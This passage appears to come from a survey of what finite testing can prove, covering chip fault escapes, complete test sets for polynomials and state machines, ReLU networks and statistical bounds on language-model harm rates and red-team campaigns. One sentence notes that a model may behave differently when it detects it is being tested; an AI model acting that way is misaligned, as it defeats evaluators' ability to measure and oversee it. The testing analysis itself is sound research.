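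Google's later measurements are much more detailed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million pass the manufacturer's tests but turn out to be defective over their lifetime, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. The problem has not improved much on newer platforms, even though they go through more manufacturing tests. The silent-corruption figures are lower bounds, since Google can count only the chips it catches. In tests, the median faulty processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days.

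Many of these chips fail inconsistently, unlike the faulty circuits in the previous section, which each compute a fixed wrong function. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defective processor can execute the same instruction twice on the same inputs and get different answers, depending on what else is happening inside the chip.

Even a stuck-at fault can cause a wrong answer the first time an operation runs and not the second. In a simulation, a small processor with one control wire stuck at 1 did the same multiplication twice in a row. The first time, it didn't wait for a number to arrive from memory and used zero instead. By the second time, the number had arrived and the answer was right.

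Vavelidou and colleagues tested for this inconsistency by modifying ordinary programs to repeat instructions and compare the results. They ran the modified programs on more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective. The programs identified 100 defective servers, and the new checks caught 39% more than the programs' existing checks of their final outputs. Of the servers they analysed, only one made errors when tested with a single instruction. The others made errors only when running longer sequences, in some cases whole programs.

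Training large AI models exposes the same problem, because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on one computation for weeks. Meta, Google and ByteDance report fairly similar rates of silent corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. Silent corruption caused about 1.4% of those failures, or roughly one every eight days. The paper also cites Google's figure of one case every one to two weeks. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents at ByteDance in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training.

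Zheng and colleagues report that, in ByteDance's experience, synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of the GPUs responsible. When they replayed the exact computation that had raised the alarm, the error rate ranged from every replay on some defective GPUs to one replay in 100 million. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 million replays to be reasonably sure of catching a GPU with the lowest error rate, even knowing which computation to use.

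Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight faulty machines and detected faults in two. All eight had passed an earlier screening, so the sample excluded the easier cases. Another report puts the detection rate of such tests at about 70%. On one GPU, the errors appeared only when the numbers being multiplied fell within certain ranges.

Some of these chips may have been sound when they left the factory. Zheng and colleagues found that only 25% of the faulty GPUs they studied showed errors in tests before deployment, while 40% first showed errors after about a year of use. They attribute these later errors to gradual wear from heavy computation. Mitra and colleagues also found many chips that fail after passing tests, but these usually fail too early for ordinary ageing to be the cause.

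A complete test set still rules out the listed faults in these chips, but only on the day of the test and at the voltage, temperature and speed the tester used. It also assumes that a fault which shows up on an input once will show up on it again. Fault coverage is a good way to compare test sets and find gaps in them, but a buyer can't use it to predict how many defective chips will get through. The only reliable way to find that out has been to check chips in use.

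A longer list of faults would help with only some of the escapes. Google returns fewer than 10% of its faulty chips to the manufacturers for analysis, choosing those that look most informative. Mitra and colleagues report that the manufacturers couldn't reproduce any error in 36% of the returned chips. Another 29% failed tests they had once passed, and 7% had been damaged on the way. For 18%, the manufacturer found and closed a gap in its tests, and for the other 10%, it knew of a gap but had no test that worked.

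Data-centre operators therefore keep testing chips after installing them. Meta (2022) found that short tests run alongside normal work could detect 70% of its fleet's data corruptions within 15 days, while the other 30% showed up only in longer tests on machines taken out of service. Lei and colleagues built a system that checks some calculations during training and slows training by 0.86%. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the computation it didn't check.

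## Systems simple enough for a finite set of tests to settle

A tester can also get a guarantee without a list of faults by knowing what family the system belongs to. For example, a tester who knows that a black box computes a straight line can check it completely with two tests.

### Fault domains and finite testability

A fault domain is a set of systems. The tester believes that the black box being tested behaves exactly like one of them but doesn't know which. Hierons's *Verdict Functions in Testing with a Fault Domain or Test Hypotheses* treats a fault domain and a set of hypotheses about the system as interchangeable, because any hypotheses define the set of systems that satisfy them. The fault domain for the single stuck-at model contains the good circuit and one faulty circuit for each listed fault.

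*A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) calls a test set complete if, for every correct and every incorrect member of a domain of possible systems, at least one test distinguishes the two. A problem is finitely testable if it has a finite complete test set. The tester only has to find out whether the system is correct, not which member of the domain it is, so even an enormous domain can be easy to test. For example, suppose the domain is all programs that turn integers into integers and whose output either always rises or always falls as the input grows, and only the rising ones are correct. The domain is infinite and its programs can be arbitrarily complicated, but running a program on 3 and 5 is enough to show whether it is correct.

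The system must also give the same output whenever it receives the same input, which some defective processors don't do. Otherwise no test set is complete, because a wrong output could fail to appear however often the tester repeats the test.

### Polynomials

The function x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes the same three tests as x² but has degree 3. A tester who knew that the degree was at most 2 could rule this function out in advance, and the tests at 0, 1 and 2 would then be complete.

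The values at d + 1 distinct points determine a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable. If two such polynomials agree at d + 1 points, their difference has degree at most d and is zero at all those points. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots, so the difference must be zero everywhere.

The number of test points needed to identify a polynomial with certainty grows exponentially with the number of variables. A polynomial in n variables, with degree up to d in each, has (d + 1)^n coefficients, so a tester needs that many points. For 20 variables and degree up to 10 in each, that is 11^20, or about 6.7 × 10^20.

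Random points do far better. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies to any nonzero polynomial of total degree d, meaning that the exponents in each term add up to at most d. If a tester picks each variable's value at random from a finite set S of numbers, the polynomial equals zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set. The tester can therefore check whether two formulas are the same polynomial by evaluating their difference at random points.

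For example, suppose a tester checks the false identity (x + y)² = x² + y². The two sides differ by 2xy, which has degree 2 and is zero only when x or y is zero. If the tester draws both values at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the lemma limits the chance of missing the error to 2%, and the exact chance is 1.99%. For the polynomial in 20 variables, the total degree is at most 200. With 20,000 numbers to draw from, a test at one random point has at most a 1% chance of missing a wrong identity, and tests at three independent points have at most a one-in-a-million chance of all missing it.

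Lecture slides from Duke University prove the lemma one variable at a time. Let k be the highest power of the first variable. The coefficient of that power is a polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by the same lemma for fewer variables it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in the first variable, which has at most k roots and so is zero with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

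For an arbitrary function, the probability p of detecting an error can be arbitrarily small. For polynomials, the degree sets a minimum for p, which is 99% in the example with 20 variables. The tester picks the points at random, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose the wrong polynomial, provided they couldn't predict the points.

In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a slightly weaker version of the lemma in 1978 for software engineers working on program testing. *Formalization of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (Kim and Tan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the lemma.

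### State machines

A state machine has a fixed number of internal states. Its output and its next state depend only on its present state and the latest input. A turnstile, for example, has two inputs, coin (c) and push (p), and coins never produce an output. When it is locked, a push gives the output "blocked" and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push gives "free" and locks it again, while another coin changes nothing.

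Because there are infinitely many sequences of coins and pushes, no finite test set can settle them all without some limit on the machine. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine could follow the specification for N inputs and then go wrong. The usual fault domain is therefore the set of all machines with at most m states.

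Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a complete test set for this domain, which engineers now call the W-method. M. P. Vasilevskii had found it independently in 1973. Suppose the specification has n states, none of them redundant, and the tested machine may have up to k more, so that m = n + k. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Find an input sequence that leads from the start to each state. For the turnstile, the empty sequence leads to "locked" and c leads to "unlocked".
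2. Find a set of sequences, called W, whose outputs distinguish every pair of states. For the turnstile, p is enough.
3. Form every test that consists of a sequence from step 1, then any k + 1 or fewer inputs, then a sequence from W.
4. Reset the machine before each test, run it, and compare the outputs with the specification.

With no extra states (k = 0), this produces p, cp, pp, ccp and cpp. The tester can drop p and cp because longer tests begin with them, which leaves pp, ccp and cpp. These three tests settle every possible sequence. A push gives "blocked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the machine must be in different states those two times, and it has only two states. A push also shows which state the previous input led to, so together the tests check both inputs in both states.

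If the machine may have one extra state, a faulty turnstile might count up to two coins, so two coins in a row pay for two people. This turnstile passes all three tests. For k = 1 the method gives six tests, and one of them, ccpp, exposes the fault because the second push gives "free" instead of "blocked".

Under this method, the turnstile needs 3 × 2^k tests for k extra states, which is 3,072 for ten extra states and about 3 million for 20. The number grows faster with more kinds of input. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst-case test suite size proportional to n³ × (number of inputs)^(k + 1), so with ten inputs each extra state multiplies that size by ten.

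A better test method can't avoid this growth. A machine might misbehave only if the first k inputs after a reset form a secret code. Such a machine needs only about k extra states, one for each step of the code. Each possible code gives a different machine in the fault domain, so a complete test set has to try every code. With ten keys and a ten-digit code, that means 10 billion tests.

Small values of k are also hard to justify because, as Vaandrager and Melse note, one extra stored bit can double the number of states. If a fault connected an unrelated 8-bit counter to the turnstile, the machine could have 512 states, and the W-method would require about 10^154 tests.

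Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, assuming each time that the correct version had no more states than the design. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs took about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. A process controller with 5 states and 4 inputs took 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that a test set covering every pair of consecutive transitions could have missed. For a telephone switching design, Chow had to reduce one module from 17 states to 11, and then checked only a few of the 135 tests.

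Vaandrager and Melse show that the same tests are conclusive for more machines than their inventors claimed. Their fault domain contains every machine whose states all lie within k inputs of a state that the sequences from step 1 reach. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, this domain with k = 2 includes machines with up to 9,309 states, whereas the older theorem covered only machines with up to 57 states. The W-method is complete for the new domain, but three newer methods that produce smaller test sets are not. The tests still miss the secret code if it is longer than k, because its last step lies too far from any normal state. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall within their domain.

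*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to some other kinds of machine, including weighted automata, which compute a number for each input sequence instead of accepting or rejecting it.

### Linear functions and self-correction

The methods so far assume that the system belongs to the family. For linear functions, tests can check that the system is at least close to linear. Let f take a string of bits and return one bit, and let x ⊕ y be the bitwise XOR of x and y. The function is linear if f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y. For example, a circuit that checks whether eight bits contain an odd number of 1s computes a linear function. If a tester knows that a function of 64 bits is linear, 64 tests determine it completely, one for each string with a single 1, because every other string can be made by XORing these.

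In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed a test that doesn't assume linearity. The tester draws x and y at random, runs the program f on x, y and x ⊕ y, and checks whether f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y). Mathematicians later proved that if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, each round fails with probability at least δ. After 299 rounds without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that f agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs. The test needs no oracle because it compares the program's outputs only with each other, but checking whether f matches the right linear function requires some known answers.

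The remaining 1% of inputs may include the ones that matter most. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to correct f's answers on these inputs without identifying them. Their method computes the answer for x by drawing a random string r and returning f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r), which would equal f(x) if f were perfectly linear. Both r and x ⊕ r are uniformly random whatever x is, so f is wrong on each at most 1% of the time, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority of 11 such results brings the error below one in 30 million.

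Suppose a program for the eight-bit parity check is wrong only on x = 10110010, which has four 1s and should give 0. The repair runs the program on a random string r and on x ⊕ r, then XORs the two outputs. If r is 01100001, then x ⊕ r is 11010011. Both strings have an odd number of 1s, so the program returns 1 for each, and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 is the right answer. The repair fails only if r is all zeros or equal to x, which is 2 chances in 256. With 64 bits and one wrong input, it would be 2 chances in 2^64, while a tester looking for that input would almost certainly never find it.

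Multiplication allows a similar repair, which would have suited Dijkstra's 27-bit multiplier. To compute xy, draw random numbers r and s and add up four products:

xy = rs + r(y − s) + (x − r)s + (x − r)(y − s).

If the numbers wrap around at a fixed size, as they do in a computer's registers, each product has a uniformly random pair of factors. A multiplier that is wrong on a fraction ε of pairs therefore gives a wrong total at most 4ε of the time.

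Self-correction needs an equation that links the answer on one input to answers on random inputs. Researchers have used self-correction to remove hidden triggers from certain simple learned models, but nobody has such an equation for a language model's answers in general.

### Test sets measured by learning theory

Testing resembles machine learning in that both draw conclusions about the remaining cases from finitely many examples. In the early 1980s Elaine Weyuker, and separately Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin, suggested calling a test set adequate if a learning program could reconstruct the tested program's behaviour from the results.

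Learning theory then gives the number of tests. Suppose the behaviour matches one of |H| possible descriptions, and that a learner picks one that fits all the test results. A description that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs survives m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad description survives is less than |H| times this. To keep it below δ, the tester needs

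m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a single description and δ = 0.05, this reduces to the rule of three, 3/ε. The extra term ln |H| is needed when the description is not fixed in advance.

Few programs come with a list of possible descriptions. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by describing which blocks of code the tests run instead of what the program outputs. Each block runs in every test, in none, or in some, so a program with n blocks has 3^n possible descriptions. Each description is a Boolean conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "block 1 runs and block 3 does not". The paper's example program classifies triangles by side length and has 16 blocks, which gives about 43 million descriptions. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the formula requires 199 tests.

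Walkinshaw and colleagues checked the bound on 7,198 Java classes, of which about 5% crashed or ran out of time or memory. On the rest, they ran the number of tests given by the formula, then twice as many. Doubling the tests raised statement coverage by more than 10 percentage points in only 22 classes, and raised the share of artificially inserted faults caught by more than 10 points in only 27. But most of the classes were tiny, with a median of about 14 coverage targets, compared with 129 for the 22 classes where statement coverage rose by more than 10 points.

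The guarantee is only that, with 90% confidence, the next random test has at most a 10% chance of contradicting the learned description, for instance by running a block that no earlier test ran. A block that runs very rarely can therefore stay untested. If the sides of the triangle are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, an average of one test in 100 is an equilateral triangle, and 199 tests have an 86% chance of including at least one. If the sides run from 1 to 100, that chance falls to 2%, though the formula still gives 199 as the number of tests needed. A test can also run a faulty line without producing an error.

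### ReLU networks

Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies ReLU, so it is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output is the result of that sum). As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only adds and multiplies by constants. Its input space therefore splits into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

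A linear function with n inputs has n weights and one constant, so n + 1 well-placed points in a region determine it. For two inputs, that means three points that don't lie on one line. A network with one input that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2) has three linear regions, with boundaries at 0 and 2. A tester who knew where the boundaries were could determine the whole function by testing two points in each region, six in all.

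The tester of a black box doesn't know where the boundaries are. Add three neurons to this network that together contribute

10^6 × [max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − a − 10^−6) + max(0, x − a − 2 × 10^−6)].

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can output zero everywhere except for a peak of height 1 and width two millionths, starting at *a*. If *a* lies between 0 and 1, a random test from that range has a 1 in 500,000 chance of landing on the peak, so even thousands of tests would probably miss it. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) finds that no bounded number of queries can recover every network's exact weights, because a peak can always be made narrower and therefore harder to find. A limit on how fast the output may change would rule out the narrowest peaks.

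The number of regions is a separate obstacle. A single layer of 100 neurons that takes a 784-pixel image as input can have 2^100 regions, one for each combination of neurons that are on and off. At 785 points per region, covering them all would take about 10^33 tests. Adding layers also multiplies the regions. The function 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. After 30 layers, with only 60 neurons, the function has over a billion straight pieces. A trained network may have far fewer regions than the maximum, but a tester can't assume that without evidence.

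A tester can recover the weights of a small network instead of visiting every region. Along a straight line through the input space, the output consists of straight segments that meet where a neuron switches on or off. Several of these bends from the same neuron determine its boundary, which determines its weights up to a scale factor. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions on the weights, an algorithm can exactly recover the function of a network with one layer of h neurons and d inputs. With high probability, the algorithm needs a number of queries roughly proportional to dh log h.

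*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) extends the approach to deeper networks, under an assumption about how their regions are arranged. Its method recovers the weights, apart from differences that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons in a layer. If all layers have the same width, recovering the first layer is expected to take only slightly more queries than the network has weights and constants.

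In the known guarantees, the upper bound on the number of queries grows rapidly with depth. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that an algorithm can recover certain multi-layer networks whose neurons compute powers instead of ReLU steps. The bound includes the network's width raised to a power that grows with the square of the number of layers. The algorithm can also produce a ReLU network that imitates the original with a small average error over random inputs, but the error on a rare input could still be large.

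All these methods need precise numerical outputs. They are even harder to apply to large language models, which have billions of weights. Most of these models also aren't piecewise linear, because they multiply internal signals by each other.

### Showing that a system belongs to the family

A complete test set can't prove that a system outside its fault domain is correct, but tests can sometimes show that a system is outside. If a box is assumed to compute a polynomial of degree at most 2 and four of its outputs don't lie on one such curve, that assumption is false. In a similar example from Hierons, the outputs of a single run of seven inputs show that a state machine has at least six states, although the fault domain allowed only four.

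Tests can't show that a system is inside the domain, since an untested input could produce behavior that no system in the domain has. Even the linearity test shows only that a function is close to linear. Evidence of exact membership has to come from how the system was built. A programmer can read the degree of a polynomial from a formula in the source code, if the program computes only that formula. A chip designer who has used 20 memory cells knows that the correct circuit has at most 2^20 states, though a manufacturing defect such as a stuck-open transistor could add hidden ones.

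Without such evidence, the limit is a guess. Chow says the tester must use judgement to estimate the number of states. The safe alternative is to count every state the hardware could hold, but Peleska (2008) notes that this number is far too large for practical testing.

It is often easy to establish that a neural network belongs to a given family, because the developer's files record how many layers and neurons it has and whether it uses ReLU steps. But the family of all networks of that size also contains networks with narrow peaks almost anywhere, so a tester needs to know more about the particular network to get a useful guarantee. The same files contain the network's weights, and anyone who can read those can try to prove the property directly.

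## What random samples of expected use can prove about failure rates

A tester who can't list the possible faults or tie a system to a simple family can still measure how often it fails. The tester draws inputs at random from the use distribution, judges each output and counts the failures. The count gives a statistical guarantee about the failure rate, and calculating it requires no knowledge of how the system works internally, so the method applies to any system, including a neural network.

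### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees k failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. Statisticians call the result a Clopper–Pearson bound, and call it exact because it uses the binomial formula itself instead of a bell curve. With no failures it reduces to the rule of three.

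For 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30% after no failures, 0.47% after one, 0.63% after two and 1.05% after five. A few failures can therefore still leave a useful guarantee for a classifier, whereas a chip is discarded if it fails a single test.

The same method also gives a lower limit. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from these two numbers. The calculation needs exact numbers of failures and trials, and Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both in nine safety documents from AI companies.

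### Conditions for the bound

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but rewordings of the same prompt are not. Benchmarks often consist of a few dozen templates, each reworded many times. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

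Anthropic sampled five Claude 2 responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt instead of by response. Readers therefore can't use the published count to calculate the failure rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

The test inputs must also follow the distribution of inputs in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each try it on 1,000 photographs. The first uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. The second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a random German pet is 90.7%. If the developer has promised 90%, both testers calculate correctly, but the first passes the system and the second fails it.

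Safety benchmarks for language models aren't designed to match ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble the queries. This is to be expected, since the prompts were written to provoke harm. They may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

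An unreliable judge weakens the bound by an amount we can calculate if we know how unreliable the judge is. Suppose it recognises only 60% of harmful answers. If it finds none in 520 prompts, the rate of recognised harm is below 0.57%, so the rate of actual harm is below 0.57 / 0.6, or about 0.95%.

Finally, the test result applies only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one could be. To be confident that a fix did no harm, a tester has to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a language model changes far more than a one-line fix does. The model must also behave the same way in the test as in use, and it may not if it reacts to signs of being tested.

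### How far a clean result should change a belief

A bound doesn't tell a regulator how much to change a prior opinion that the model is unsafe. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio. Suppose an unsafe model would give harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts, and an acceptable one to a smaller fraction rp. In most of Kaur's examples r is 0.5, because safety reports often claim to have halved the rate of harm. The likelihood ratio of n clean results is the chance of getting them from the unsafe model divided by the chance of getting them from the acceptable one:

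Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. For p = 1% and 520 prompts, Λ is about 0.07, so a clean run divides the odds by about 14. For p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so a clean run would lower a 50% chance that the model is unsafe only to 43.5%.

Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds by τ or less:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

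At a harm rate of 1%, it takes 138 prompts to halve the odds and 458 to divide them by ten. The rule-of-three standard, a 95% chance of catching such a model, requires 299. AdvBench has 520 prompts, enough to meet all three standards.

| Effect of a clean run on the odds that the model is unsafe | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
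| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the prior odds are O, Kaur's rule is τ = 1/(LO). A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad needs τ = 0.01, the bottom row of the table.

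These numbers also depend on r. If the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, halving the odds at p = 1% would take only 69 prompts. It takes more prompts to rule out a bad model in favour of one that is half as bad.

Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, even a clean run can't halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with making biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

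The threshold depends on how many prompts the budget allows. Ten times as many would lower it to 1.4 in a million, provided the extra prompts were independent of the old ones and of each other.

Kaur also says that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run is stronger evidence of safety than a run with one harmful answer. This is true but can mislead, because one harmful answer in 520 prompts is also evidence that the model is acceptable. An unsafe model with this rate would average 5.2 harmful answers. Seeing just one makes the odds that the model is unsafe about seven times smaller, compared with 14 times for a clean run. A single harmful answer counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%.

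Kaur applied the formulas to eight evaluation suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to detect a harm rate of 1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 12% chance of completing the largest suite without giving a harmful answer.

None of the eight suites in the audit is large enough to compare two models reliably at low harm rates. If one model is harmful on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, AdvBench has only a 23% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and the largest suite has a 59% chance. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. The audit compares sample sizes and does not rank the suites, because it uses assumed harm rates and the suites measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice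 questions.

### Attacks that can tell a safe model from an unsafe one

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to make it misbehave. A skilled attacker may find in an afternoon failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Kaur's formula also applies to red teaming. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

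Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If both are 90%, a failed campaign is no evidence of safety, because the attack works equally well on both kinds of model. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which doesn't show how far apart q₁ and q₀ are.

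These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are difficult to measure. To estimate q₁, a laboratory has to run the same attack on a reference model that it knows is dangerous. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Estimating q₀ requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A campaign also counts as only one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

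### Sampling from a model of operating conditions

A self-driving vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as certain roads, weather and traffic. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to these conditions so that testers can draw test cases in realistic proportions.

The modeller lists the things that can appear in a scene and their properties in a structured form, and divides each property into a few classes. For a railway, the classes might range from gentle to sharp for track curves and from calm to strong for wind. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case with a probability. If three in seven German pets are dogs and a third of those dogs are black, "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. The tester draws combinations at random according to these probabilities and finds or simulates a concrete scene for each.

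A realistic model has too many combinations for anyone to fill in by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller only how often each property occurs overall and roughly how the properties depend on each other (for example, that warm weather is more common in summer), and an algorithm computes the rest.

Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of tests. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the tester expects. Then

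n ≥ [z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²,

where α is the risk of rejecting a system as good as expected, β is the risk of accepting one that fails at the rate p₀, and the z values come from the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5%). If p₀ is 1%, p is 0.5% and both risks are 5%, this gives about 3,130 tests. That is ten times as many as the 299 clean tests of the simplest plan, but a system with a failure rate of 0.5% would survive 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. For a detector that may miss one person in a million on the tracks, the formula gives about 32 million tests.

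Testers can also reuse old results by weighting them, as long as they tested every class. The first tester in the pet example can multiply the accuracy on dogs by 3/7 and the accuracy on cats by 4/7, then add the two to get 90.7%. Wiesbrock notes that this changes the statistical confidence. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the 100 dogs, and the weighted result is only about as precise as one from 340 randomly chosen photographs.

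A system can also meet an overall requirement while working badly for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses light-skinned people on the tracks once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement. To show that the system is safe for both groups, the tester has to check that it meets the requirement for each one separately, which takes roughly twice as many tests.

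The method depends on an accurate model of the operating conditions. Ideally, the modeller would keep dividing classes until the system was equally likely to fail on every case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice, but reports experiments in which even rough models gave better estimates than test sets that ignore frequencies. The approach suits a railway line, for which there are weather statistics and track maps. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

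### An obstacle detector for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a calculation of this kind to assess a detector against a safety target. The detector is for a slow freight train with no staff on board, which must not miss an obstacle on the track more than once in 10 million hours. It has three modules, each with two channels that use separate cameras. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The train brakes if any channel reports an obstacle.

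The tester first sorts the images that the network recognises as obstacles into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network's output stays at "obstacle". The tester then draws random pictures of real obstacles until every class has come up at least once.

Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect a full set of coupons from cereal boxes. If the classes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average number of draws is

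∫ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x))(1 − e^(−p₂x)) …] dx, taken from 0 to infinity.

With 50 equally common classes, the tester needs 225 random pictures on average to see every class at least once. If one class comes up only once in 10,000 pictures, the average is at least 10,000. The tester then supposes that there is one more class, made up of obstacles the network misses, and works out how many pictures would almost certainly include one of them. If none turns up in that many pictures, the tester concludes that the list of classes is complete.

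Gleirscher and colleagues propose this method as requiring less effort than counting failures in a plain random sample. It ensures that the sample includes every class the network knows. But an obstacle outside all these classes is one that the network misses, and both methods have the same chance of drawing one. By the rule of three, finding a type of missed obstacle that appears in one in 10,000 pictures still takes about 30,000 pictures. Gleirscher and colleagues give no total number of pictures for their detector and do not estimate the testing effort, which they leave to later work.

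The low failure rate comes from combining channels. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, which is realistic for current technology. If the channels fail independently, both channels in a module miss 0.04², or 0.16%, and all three modules miss 0.0016³, or about four in a billion. The train meets an obstacle or bad visibility twice a day, so the detector fails about 3.4 × 10^−10 times per hour, nearly 300 times better than the target. A single module would fail about 1.3 × 10^−4 times per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10^−5, which doesn't follow from its own numbers.)

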